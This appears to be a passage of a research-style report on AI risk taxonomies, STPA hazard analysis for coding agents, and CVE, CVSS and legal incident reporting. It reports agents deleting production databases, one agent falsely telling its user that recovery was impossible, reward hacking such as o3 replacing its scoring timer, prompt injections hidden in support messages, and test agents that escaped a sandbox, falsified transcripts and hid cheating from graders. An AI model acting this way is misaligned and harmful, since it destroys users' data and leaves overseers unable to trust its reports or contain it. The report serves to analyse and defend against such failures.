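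Shortened testing is what Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind, but it doesn't clearly pass DeepMind's test for structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe are concerned with the general level of risk, while DeepMind's definition applies to a particular harm. A single engineer who left automatic emergency braking switched on would probably have prevented the Uber crash. In the example of the five companies, full testing by whichever company released the faulty model would probably have prevented that fault, but choosing one company in advance and making it careful would hardly have lowered the total risk.

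Shah and colleagues also give a second description of structural risk, as harm that nobody intends and whose cause lasts long enough that people could in principle counteract it. Competition fits this description more easily than the first. The classification affects the remedy, because a company can repair its own model, but only a rule that applies to all five companies would stop the race to cut testing.

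The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) handles such a case better by separating risks from "cross-cutting risk factors", conditions that contribute to several risks at once. Competition can lead developers to rush testing, which can let through a model that is easy to misuse, misaligned or merely unreliable. It therefore seems more natural to treat competition as a factor behind the other three areas than as a fourth area alongside them.

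### Objections to the four areas

Shah and colleagues accept the objection that real failures have several causes. They write that their scheme "is not a categorization", and that the areas are neither exclusive nor exhaustive. The areas group routes to harm that call for similar defences. If a misaligned system recruited a criminal to help it steal its own weights, DeepMind would use the defences for both misuse and misalignment.

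This is a good reply as long as the defences can be added together, but they may sometimes conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. This might happen because a model that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a user who wants to cause harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think alignment without this side effect is possible in principle, but a team that worked only on misalignment could easily overlook the problem.

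Shah and colleagues argue that defences strong enough to stop an adversary should also prevent harm from mistakes. This is plausible for a system that checks every action before it takes effect, but less convincing for restricting access to vetted customers, because an honest customer's agent can still delete the wrong database.

"Knowingly" is also hard to apply, because a successful probe is evidence that a factor is present in a model, but an unsuccessful one may just be a bad probe. Whether an AI failure counts as a mistake can therefore depend on how good the researchers' tools are. The broad definition also includes biases that a model can't report, which stretches what most people mean by knowing. In DeepMind's own public summary, Dragan and colleagues leave out "knowingly" and define misalignment as the pursuit of a goal that differs from human intentions. They also say "accidents"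 where the longer paper says "mistakes". A biased loan model may not be misaligned by their definition, since a bias need not be a goal.

DeepMind's definitions of misuse and misalignment both refer to harm the developer didn't intend, so a developer who plants a backdoor or knowingly sells a harmful product has no obvious place in the scheme. Critch and Russell's tree has places for both. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, an online discussion about existential risk from AI, one commenter places negligence between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the lead author of DeepMind's paper, comments there that calling a product failure an accident doesn't excuse anyone, since people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. To him, "structural" suggests much more strongly that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. If others hear the word the same way, a company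 that cut its testing under pressure from competitors has an incentive to call the resulting failure structural.

Structural risk can also become a catch-all for risks that don't fit the other three categories. Shah and colleagues' examples include AI companions that distract people from relationships, stable dictatorships, the possible consciousness of AI systems, and deniable attacks that AI makes easier. These have little in common except that they are hard for one developer to solve.

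The contents of the "systemic" group in the international reports have also changed between editions. According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), the first full report covered labour markets, unequal AI research between countries, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition lists only two systemic risks, to labour markets and to human autonomy. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* acknowledges that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe originally treated structure as a perspective, which avoids much of this difficulty because a perspective can apply to any failure and doesn't need a boundary.

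### Would two people choose the same category?

A shared classification is of limited use if people apply it differently. Slattery and colleagues say they have not formally tested whether independent users can reliably sort new risks with their taxonomies, and they recommend a study with outside coders. Their results suggest that some of the taxonomies' questions are hard to answer. For 21% of the coded risks, the cause was an interaction between humans and AI or was unclear, and about 30% had no clearly specified intent. Some of this vagueness presumably comes from the original documents.

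Such a study would have to allow for lucky agreement. If two people assigned causes at random in the proportions that Slattery and colleagues found, they would agree on

0.42² + 0.38² + 0.21² ≈ 36%

of the risks. Suppose that two real coders agreed on 70%. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, compares their improvement over chance with the largest possible improvement:

(0.70 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.53

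The two coders would have achieved only about half of the possible improvement.

For DeepMind's purpose, disagreements about how to classify a failure matter more when they lead to different safeguards. Two engineers who disagree about whether the deleted database was a mistake or misalignment may still install the same check on deletions. If they disagree about whether the cinema tickets were misuse or misalignment, the one who calls it misuse will screen customers who did nothing wrong.

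Many developers seem to need more help with defending against AI failures than with recognising the risks. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners who build software on existing AI models and surveyed another 86. Developers were generally aware of possible failures but often didn't do enough about them, especially when preparing a project and choosing a model. Their main difficulty was a lack of concrete guidance.

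## Can hazard analysis replace the model of an attacker?

Safety engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing often use hazard analysis. They list the outcomes they want to prevent and work back to the conditions that could produce them, without first deciding whether the cause will be an attacker, a broken part or a mistake. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), grew out of safety engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents, and researchers have recently begun to apply it to AI.

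### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Older methods of hazard analysis mostly look for parts that fail. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers work out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis (FTA), they start from an accident and trace back to the combinations of failures that could lead to it. If they can give each failure a probability, they can combine these into a figure for the whole system.

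The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) argues that this approach suited electromechanical machines but doesn't suit software or people, whose failures don't follow a stable probability. It also mentions an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

Some accidents happen even though every part does what its designers specified. NASA's Mars Polar Lander had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown. In Leveson and Thomas's account, the legs produced false signals as they unfolded, and the software took these for a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Engineers had expected the false signals, but nobody had put them in the software's requirements. Slides hosted by INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, use the lander to distinguish safety from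 reliability. Its software was reliable, since it would have done the same thing every time, but it was unsafe. A coding agent that always cheats on its tests is also reliable but unsafe.

In Leveson's accident model, STAMP, safety is a control problem. A controller, which can be a person, a team or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller also has a process model, which is its picture of the process's state. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses these terms to describe the lander's crash. False feedback led to a wrong process model, in which the lander was on the ground, and this led to an unsafe command to turn off the thrusters. A broken part can cause inadequate control, but so can missing feedback, a bad requirement, or two controllers who each assume that the other will act.

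### The four steps of STPA

An analysis begins with losses, which are outcomes that people with a stake in the system won't accept. The analysts then list hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. For example, a release of radioactive material from a power plant is a hazard. Whether it hurts anyone depends partly on the wind, which engineers can't control, so they concentrate on the release. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage.

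In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with which commands and which feedback.

The third step is to go through every command, or control action, and look for ways in which it could lead to a hazard. There are four:

1. The controller doesn't give the command when the system needs it.
2. The controller gives the command when it is harmful.
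3. The controller gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The command stops too soon or continues too long. (This applies only to commands that last for some time.)

Leveson and Thomas say that this list is provably complete. Each entry also has to state the context that makes the command unsafe. For example, *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes two coding agents that each deleted a table from a live system while debugging. Both were temporary tables that the developer had just made and meant to rebuild, so no production data was lost. The same command could have been disastrous on a different table.

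Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could happen. The controller might fail physically, follow a bad procedure, receive a bad command from another controller, or have a wrong process model. The analysts also consider how a safe command could go wrong on its way to the process.

### A coding agent and a shop's database

An invented online shop shows how the steps work. It has a production database, which holds real orders, and a staging database for tests. A coding agent can run migrations, which are scripts that change a database's structure or contents. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) lists the migration commands "prisma migrate reset" and "alembic downgrade base" among commands that reset or drop a database's contents.

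The shop's owners choose two losses, and the analysts identify a hazard for each:

- **L-1:** Customers lose goods or money. **H-1:** Order records are missing or wrong, and there is no good copy.
- **L-2:** The shop can't take orders. **H-2:** The shop's software and its database are in incompatible formats.

Neither hazard necessarily leads to a loss. Missing records may do no harm if every order has already arrived, and incompatible formats may not matter at four in the morning.

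The control structure is simple. A developer gives the agent a task, the agent sends "run migration" to a migration tool, and the tool changes a database. Test results and error messages go back to the agent and the developer. The command can be unsafe in all four ways:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Not given** | The agent doesn't run the migration when a new version of the shop's software needs it | H-2 |
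| **Given** | The agent runs a migration that deletes or overwrites production records when there is no tested backup out of its reach | H-1 |
| **Wrong time or order** | The agent runs the migration while the old version of the software still needs the columns it removes | H-2 |
| **Wrong duration** | The agent stops the migration when only half the orders are in the new format | H-2 |

The analysts get a safety constraint by turning an unsafe control action round. The second row gives:

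*The agent must not run a migration that deletes or overwrites production records unless there is a tested backup out of its reach.*

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes three real incidents in which coding agents deleted production data, and in each one the data survived somewhere out of the agent's reach. At DataTalks.Club, the agent deleted the automatic snapshots along with the database, and the data was restored a day later from a copy that Amazon's support staff held. At PocketOS, the backups were on the same storage volume that the agent deleted, and the hosting provider recovered the data from its own backups. The third agent, on the Replit platform, told its user that restoring the data was impossible, but the platform's rollback worked.

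### One constraint, three causes

The constraint doesn't mention an attacker. Several quite different causes could lead the agent to break it:

| Cause | What happens | Type of loss scenario | Further remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Injected instruction** | A customer hides an instruction to purge old orders in a support message that the agent reads | Misleading input | Keep customers' text separate from instructions |
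| **Habit learned by reward hacking** | A test fails because some orders have negative totals, so the agent deletes those orders and the test passes | Bad procedure for choosing actions | Correct what training rewards |
| **Plain misreading** | A developer asks for a cleanup of staging, and the agent takes production for staging | Wrong process model | Use separate credentials and clearer labels |

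If the migration tool checks for a backup before it runs the script, the check works the same way in all three cases. The attacker is one cause among several, and the shop's owners need to know about the attacker mainly to choose the further remedy. However, the check doesn't stop the deletion when a good backup exists. The owners can then restore the missing orders, but only if somebody notices the loss before the backup expires.

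Kaya and colleagues tested tasks much like these three. In 9,468 trials, they gave six small open-weight models access to a synthetic shop on nine database systems. One task hid an instruction in a support note, another asked the agent to repair a revenue report that failed because of five orders with negative totals, and a third asked it to clean up staging. The report task offers the same kind of shortcut, though it doesn't show that any model had learned to delete data through reward hacking.

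They tried the least-privilege settings that database makers recommend, which mostly stop an agent from dropping whole tables but let it delete rows. On four of the systems, these settings barely changed the loss of original rows. Between a third and a little over half of that loss came from deletions requested in the hidden instruction. A constraint therefore has to cover every command that can destroy records. The shop's migration tool could, for instance, run each script on a copy of the data first and count the rows that disappear.

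Another result resembles the lander case. On Valkey, one of the systems, every connection starts in database 0, where the experimenters had put the production data. In 23 of the 57 trials with losses there, a command that the agent had meant for staging emptied production instead, even though the database and the command both worked as designed.

Backups did better when the researchers ran scripted mistakes on four relational databases, with no AI model involved. The minimum backup that the databases' makers recommend undid every loss of protected rows. The study has limits, since Kaya and colleagues develop a database tool, the AI models used elsewhere in the study were small, and only three of seven preregistered hypotheses met their criteria. The finding about lost rows comes from an analysis they added later.

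### Security with and without attackers

STPA has a security variant, STPA-Sec. The early steps are the same, except that analysts may speak of vulnerabilities as well as hazards and of insecure as well as unsafe control actions. In the last step, they add deliberate actions to the loss scenarios. For example, a missile crew might mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy because equipment failed or because somebody faked a signal, and they would give the same unsafe command in either case. Leveson and Thomas's handbook similarly advises analysts who include security in ordinary STPA to consider whether an adversary could have introduced the flaw in a controller's procedure.

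The case for this order of work is that it is easier for a company to list a handful of unacceptable losses than to list everyone who might attack it. The company also has more control over its own systems than over its attackers. Some benchmarks make a similar separation. *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for coding agents, lists nine classes of unsafe action, such as destructive operations, and records the source of an attack separately.

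But knowledge of attackers still matters once the analysts reach the loss scenarios. If the migration tool gets the backup's status from a file that the agent can edit, an attacker may get the agent to change it. An analyst who considered only misreadings might miss this. An agent prone to reward hacking might edit the file too, much as o3 replaced the timer that scored its work. So analysts need to consider deliberate tampering with a check even when they don't expect an intruder.

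A constraint against losing records also won't prevent theft. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a control outside the model that permits actions only in an approved order. If a hidden instruction tells a release agent to deploy its software before a person has approved it, the control can block the deployment. It can't catch a secret the agent sends inside a permitted call. In STPA, the shop would need to add the loss of confidential data to its list and repeat the steps.

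### Road vehicles that work as designed

The car industry has separate standards for dangers that STPA can treat together. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm from a system that has no fault but can't handle the situation it is in. For example, a working camera might fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying too much on an assistance system, but not cyberattacks.

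ISO 21448 divides driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers try to make the known hazardous situations safe and to discover the unknown ones through testing. The car industry therefore has a recognised place for failures with no attacker and no broken part, which had no place in the Berkeley classification. ISO 21448 is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, because "intended functionality" assumes that somebody can describe what the product is for. IEC 63187, a newer standard in development, doesn't depend on a particular technology, but *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reports a view that the standard doesn't fully deal with advanced general-purpose AI.

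### Does STPA find more than the older methods?

Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA found everything the older methods found, and more, in every comparison made by 2018. They also say it took much less time and money. They helped develop the method, so they are hardly neutral, and other comparisons have had more mixed results.

In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students analysed safety-critical software. Those using STPA were on average 12% more effective than those using FMEA and 21% more effective than those using FTA. But STPA took 22 minutes longer than FMEA and 28 minutes longer than FTA, which contradicts the claim about time, at least for beginners. Sulaman (2017) compared FMEA and STPA on a collision-avoidance system for cars and found that they gave similar results. Teikari reviewed the methods for control systems in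 nuclear plants and found that STPA had revealed faults that older methods had missed, but only in some systems.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. An analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That judgement was made in hindsight, but it suggests that the method can be useful without a large team.

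None of these comparisons involved a language model. STPA's ability to include failures in which nothing breaks matters more here than the extra 12% it found in a classroom. An analyst who thought of it could also add "the agent misreads its task" to an FMEA, but examining a system part by part leads there less directly.

### From one agent to a whole company

Early work on AI mostly explored whether the method could transfer. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) translated Leveson's lessons into advice for AI developers, for example that reliable components aren't enough for safety and that operators' errors partly result from their environment. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reports interviews with practitioners in the machine-learning industry about using STPA and FMEA. It found that the methods could give structure to work on social and ethical risks but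 would be hard to fit into such a fast-moving industry. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied STPA to three real cases, concluded that its steps carried over easily, and turned them into a guideline that graduate students helped to test.

Hazard analysis works well for language-model agents with narrow jobs. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) analysed a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. Without any attacker involved, the agent moves the meeting and discloses the reason in an email to colleagues.

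Doshi and colleagues listed what each affected person would value, turned those values into losses, and derived requirements from them. One requirement became a rule that no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. A program outside the agent would check each email against the rule before it was sent. The researchers built a formal model of this system and searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The search quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the agent reschedule events and notify people. The result applies to the formal model, not to a working product, and it depends on correct labels. If a private appointment were labelled "public", an email revealing it would pass the check.

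Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a whole AI company that uses coding agents internally. They based their description of a typical company on public documents and assumed that it already had sandboxes, monitoring and human review. Their list of hazards includes safeguards that don't match what the model can do. They found a controller in the published frameworks with authority to expand the use of a model, but none with authority to reduce it. They also questioned a 30-minute delay in monitoring. An agent that ran one command every ten seconds would run 180 commands in that time, so a correct decision to stop it could come too late. Carlucci and colleagues stress that these are gaps in what companies publish and may not exist inside the companies.

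Training can also be part of the control structure. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduces DeepSTPA, an extended version of STPA that covers the development process and the finer workings of the machine-learning component. DeepSTPA identified more hazards, causes and remedies than plain STPA. According to the paper, this is unsurprising because DeepSTPA includes more control actions, but the analysis also took longer and was more complicated.

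This extension makes reward hacking much easier to describe. The developer is the controller, training is the process, and the average reward is the feedback. In the toy calculation of a model that learns to cheat, a developer who watched only the reward would have had a wrong process model, as the lander's software did. The unsafe control action is releasing the model when its programs pass tests but don't work. Benign fine-tuning fits too, except that the feedback is missing rather than misleading. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on clinical questions and never retests its refusals can't know that the model has lost them.

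### Where the method runs out

STPA's last step depends on explaining why a controller acts as it does. Engineers can inspect the design of an aircraft's automatic brake and see, for example, that wheel-speed readings may briefly drop to zero during a skid, and that the software might then register the plane as stopped. Nobody can inspect a language model's process model in this way, so the analyst can list an injected instruction, a learned habit and a misreading as possible causes but may be unable to tell which one caused the action.

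STPA has always included people, such as pilots, whose minds are no easier to inspect than an AI agent's workings. Leveson and Thomas also require each unsafe control action to describe the actual state of the world, not what the controller believes, so the shop's constraint holds whatever the agent "thought" it was doing. This works well for preventing failures but less well for diagnosing them. People have long experience of how pilots go wrong, and they can ask a pilot what happened. In Kaya and colleagues' experiment, the agent left no usable account of its actions in at least 20% of the trials that caused damage, mostly because it ran out of turns before it could report.

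Analysts may also fail to imagine what an optimiser will find. The four ways of being unsafe may be complete, but the contexts aren't. If ten yes-or-no facts affect whether a command is safe, there are

4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096

combinations to consider for that command alone. Training can try very large numbers of actions and keep whatever earns reward, including combinations that no analyst would have thought worth checking. The July break-in shows a related problem. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another, so a control structure based on the intended design would have contained no message board.

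A partial remedy is to state hazards broadly. "Agents under test exchange messages" covers any route the agents might use, and a monitor can look for the effects of the exchange. Analysts can also revise the control structure when they learn of a new route. Mylius suggests that language models could do part of the analysis, since STPA divides it into small, well-defined tasks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents such a tool, applies STPA to the tool itself, and derives 29 principles for governing it. More thorough searching helps, but a model might overlook the same loopholes as the analysts it assists, and testing the real system is probably the only way to find some of them.

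STPA is also a worst-case method that doesn't estimate probabilities, so the shop can't use it to find out whether hidden instructions or misreadings will delete more orders. The shop can rank STPA's entries by the seriousness of the losses they lead to, but a common cause and a very rare one rank equally if they end in the same loss. That is a drawback for a company deciding what to pay for first.

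Carlucci and colleagues reply that the numbers for catastrophic loss of control over AI wouldn't be trustworthy anyway. There are no past cases to count, no agreed way to break the path to disaster into steps, and no mature tests of how inclined models are to take those steps. Combining made-up numbers can also mislead. If two safeguards each fail independently 1% of the time, they fail together once in 10,000 cases. But if one misleading log entry can fool both the agent and the model that monitors it, those two safeguards may fail together in nearly one in 100 cases.

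This reply is much less convincing for ordinary failures, because researchers can count them. In one arm of Kaya and colleagues' study, the share of trials with permanent losses ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% depending on the model. A company could use STPA to decide which events to look for, and run experiments to estimate how often they happen.

The results also depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts working from the same documents to draw different control structures and find different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, because analysts write down each judgement and others can challenge it. Mylius's analysis of an AI company's internal research agent lists 18 hazards, well above the handbook's recommended maximum, while Carlucci and colleagues list eight for a broadly similar setting.

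Finally, analysts have to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas draw the boundary around what the designers can control, although a loss may fall on people outside it. An analysis of OpenAI's test could therefore have counted harm to other companies as a loss and "an agent reaches the internet" as a hazard, even if no one had thought of Hugging Face. The boundary is manageable for a single company. Carlucci and colleagues draw theirs around the developer and leave harm to society to a separate, higher level of analysis.

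It's harder to draw a boundary around a chatbot that people use for almost anything. Doshi and colleagues chose a calendar agent partly because it is difficult to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one. Emergent misalignment shows the difficulty. An analyst can write that the model must not give malicious advice in response to an ordinary question, but the control action is then a piece of text and the controlled process is a person's life. There is no migration tool between them to run a simple check, so the developer would need another model to judge the advice, and that model's process model would be just as hard to inspect.

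## How are failures without an attacker reported, scored and repaired?

A security flaw found in a product normally gets an entry in a public catalogue, a severity score and a patch, and the law sometimes requires a report to the authorities. An AI agent that misreads its task and deletes a shop's orders can do as much damage as an intruder, but parts of this process are based on the assumption that there was an attacker.

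### An entry in the catalogue

The main catalogue is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each publicly disclosed flaw its own identifier. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program, many of which make the products concerned, decide what gets an entry. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product "that can be exploited", causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition then adds conditions or behaviours that allow somebody or something to violate a security policy, even an implicit one.

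The second half could cover some failures without an attacker. The rules also forbid rejecting an entry only because the product uses AI, and they count a loss of availability as a security impact. The shop's agent might therefore qualify, since the shop presumably had an implicit policy against deleting live orders. A coding model that returns the expected test answers probably wouldn't, because it violates no security policy.

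An entry must name an affected product and the type or cause of the flaw, and it should list the versions that fix it. The easiest entry to write for the shop's agent would describe the software around the model. It might state that version 2.1 runs destructive scripts without checking for a backup and that version 2.2 adds the check. That would be accurate and useful to other shops, but it would leave out why the model tried to delete the orders.

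The rules also advise against entries for products that were never publicly available, which seems to exclude the internal research model behind most of the July break-in. In doubtful cases, though, they favour creating an entry so that people can at least discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue.

### Scoring an attack that nobody made

Security teams usually rate a flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which belongs to FIRST, a non-profit that supports incident response teams. Version 4.0 has 11 base metrics, and *Anatomy of a CVSS v4.0 Vector String* notes that all of them are required. The table shows the permitted values from Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* and an attempt to score an agent that deletes the shop's order table unprompted. Each of the last three rows covers two metrics, one for the flawed system and one for other systems harmed as a result.

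| Base metric | Permitted values | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack vector** | Network, adjacent, local, physical | No natural value: nobody attacks from anywhere |
| **Attack complexity** | Low, high | No natural value: nobody has to get round a defence |
| **Attack requirements** | None, present | Present, by analogy: the agent needs access to live data |
| **Privileges required** | None, low, high | No natural value: the shop had already given the agent its access |
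| **User interaction** | None, passive, active | None, if setting the agent an ordinary task doesn't count |
| **Confidentiality** | None, low, high | None |
| **Integrity** | None, low, high | High: the order records are gone |
| **Availability** | None, low, high | High: the shop can't take orders |

The impact metrics work well because the loss of records is the same whoever deleted them. The scorer only has to decide whether the database is part of the flawed system or a separate system that the agent damaged.

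The three metrics without a natural value can change the score a great deal. This is easiest to calculate in the older version 3.1, which turns each choice into a number. If the agent and the database count as one system, the score is

6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. C, I and A are the impacts on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The other letters stand for attack vector, attack complexity, privileges required and user interaction. A high impact is worth 0.56 and no impact is worth 0, so the first part comes to 5.18 for the deleted orders. With user interaction set to "none" (0.85), the rest depends on what the scorer invents for the other three:

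| Vector, complexity, privileges | Second part | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, low, none | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89 | 9.1 | Critical |
| Local, low, low | 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.83 | 7.1 | High |
| Physical, high, high | 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.44 × 0.27 × 0.85 = 0.17 | 5.4 | Medium |

One could argue for the first row because no outsider needs to do anything difficult, or for the second because the agent works inside the shop's systems with ordinary permissions. The third is far-fetched but consistent with the facts.

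CVSS also has no base metric for how often a failure happens. Frequency matters less for an ordinary flaw, which an attacker can trigger at will, but it may be the first thing a shop wants to know about its agent. The base metrics are also supposed to describe qualities that are "constant over time and across user environments", a phrase quoted in CYRISMA's *Understanding CVSS and What’s New in Version 4.0*, but an agent's tendency to delete data can vary with its instructions, its tools and the names of the databases. Version 4.0 has supplemental metrics, including one for human safety and one for how easily a system recovers, but they don't change the score, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*.

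### What developers have to report

Lawmakers have had more freedom to start from the harm. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of the largest AI models. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
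2. harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model's deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

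Only the first kind seems written with an intruder in mind, and even that might cover a model that copied out its own weights. The fourth requires no injury, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same four kinds, as set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI offers developers one way to meet their duties under the AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce for these models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

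| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intruder needed?** | Normally for the first kind only | Same | No, though an intruder may cause a cybersecurity breach |
| **Loss of control** | If it kills or injures, or does catastrophic harm | Same | If it leads to a serious harm on the code's list |
| **Deception by a model** | Yes, with the limits above | Same | If it leads to a serious harm on the code's list |
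| **First report** | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer knows or reasonably believes it has happened | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| **Imminent danger to life** | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline among those summarised here |

The New York deadlines come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The EU code allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) also lists serious harm to health, property or the environment, and violations of fundamental rights, as reportable. A biased loan assistant damages none of the three properties that security protects, but its bias could be reportable as a violation of fundamental rights if it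 ran on a model that the code covers. Developers also have to include a root cause analysis, update the report every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

The July break-in at Hugging Face was an early test of the California law. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody was injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three kinds of reportable incident. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law also expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running.

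That exclusion is narrower than KQED suggests. It covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. Some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts and tried to hide cheating from the grader, so a lawyer could at least argue that the fourth kind applied. The outcome would then depend on whether the agents' behavior showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law provides no test for that.

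An earlier version of New York's bill, on the State Senate's website, was broader. It counted a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request, as a "safety incident" if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The governor signed that version in December 2025, but the 2026 amendment replaced this definition with California's four kinds of incident. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

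Other developers may learn little even from a reportable incident, because California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027.

### Learning from incidents

Public databases partly fill this gap. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI systems, whether or not there was an attacker. At a workshop on AI incidents that NIST held in 2026, the database's director, Sean McGregor, was due to argue that incidents taken in isolation give little insight into how likely they are to recur. NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* also summarises a talk by Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University, who compares AI records with those in aviation and cybersecurity. She finds that AI records rely on second-hand accounts and lack detail about the systems involved. She proposes, among other remedies, a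 federal database with mandatory disclosure and a confidential way to submit reports.

NIST still sorted the main talks by whether they involved an attacker, dividing them into "AI Under Attack" and "Misuse and Malfunction". The two categories overlapped. In the session on attacks, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services listed silent drift in a model's behaviour, which can happen without an attacker, among the problems that may not set off an alarm. He also described choices that responders don't face with ordinary software, such as whether to kill an agent halfway through a task or roll a model back to an earlier version while other systems depend on it.

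Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued in the same session that the usual stages of incident response still apply to agents, but that each has a weak point. Signs of trouble may appear in the model's reasoning. Responders have to contain an agent by limiting what it is authorised to do rather than by isolating parts of a network. Investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident unless somebody recorded the conditions beforehand. These points would be as useful for dealing with an agent that misread its task as for one that an attacker had hijacked.

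### Patching a flaw and changing a habit

Hugging Face's side of the repair after the July break-in was familiar. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists large-scale credential replacement among the measures that worked. A company that revokes a stolen password can check that it no longer grants access. A patch is a little less certain, and the CVE rules allow for fixes that leave part of the flaw in place. But an engineer can usually find the faulty lines, change them and explain why the old attack no longer works.

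Because a learned tendency has no faulty line of code to fix, the developer may have to correct the reward, remove training tasks that rewarded cheating, or train the model further, and then check whether its behaviour has changed. Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if that version lacked the tendency. OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing had increased over a training run, so an earlier version might have probed less often but still had the tendency.

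The tendency may also appear in related models. A model fine-tuned from a faulty one starts with the same weights, and a new model trained on the same faulty tasks could learn the same cheats. The CVE rules assign a single entry to products that are vulnerable because they share code, and normally assign separate entries otherwise. They don't specify whether shared weights or training data count as shared code.

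### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose that a model deleted live data in 1% of cleanup tasks, and that after retraining it completes 100 test tasks without doing so. This is weak evidence of a repair, because a model that still failed 1% of the time would pass all 100 with a probability of

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

More generally, a model with failure rate p gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

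(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures per million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
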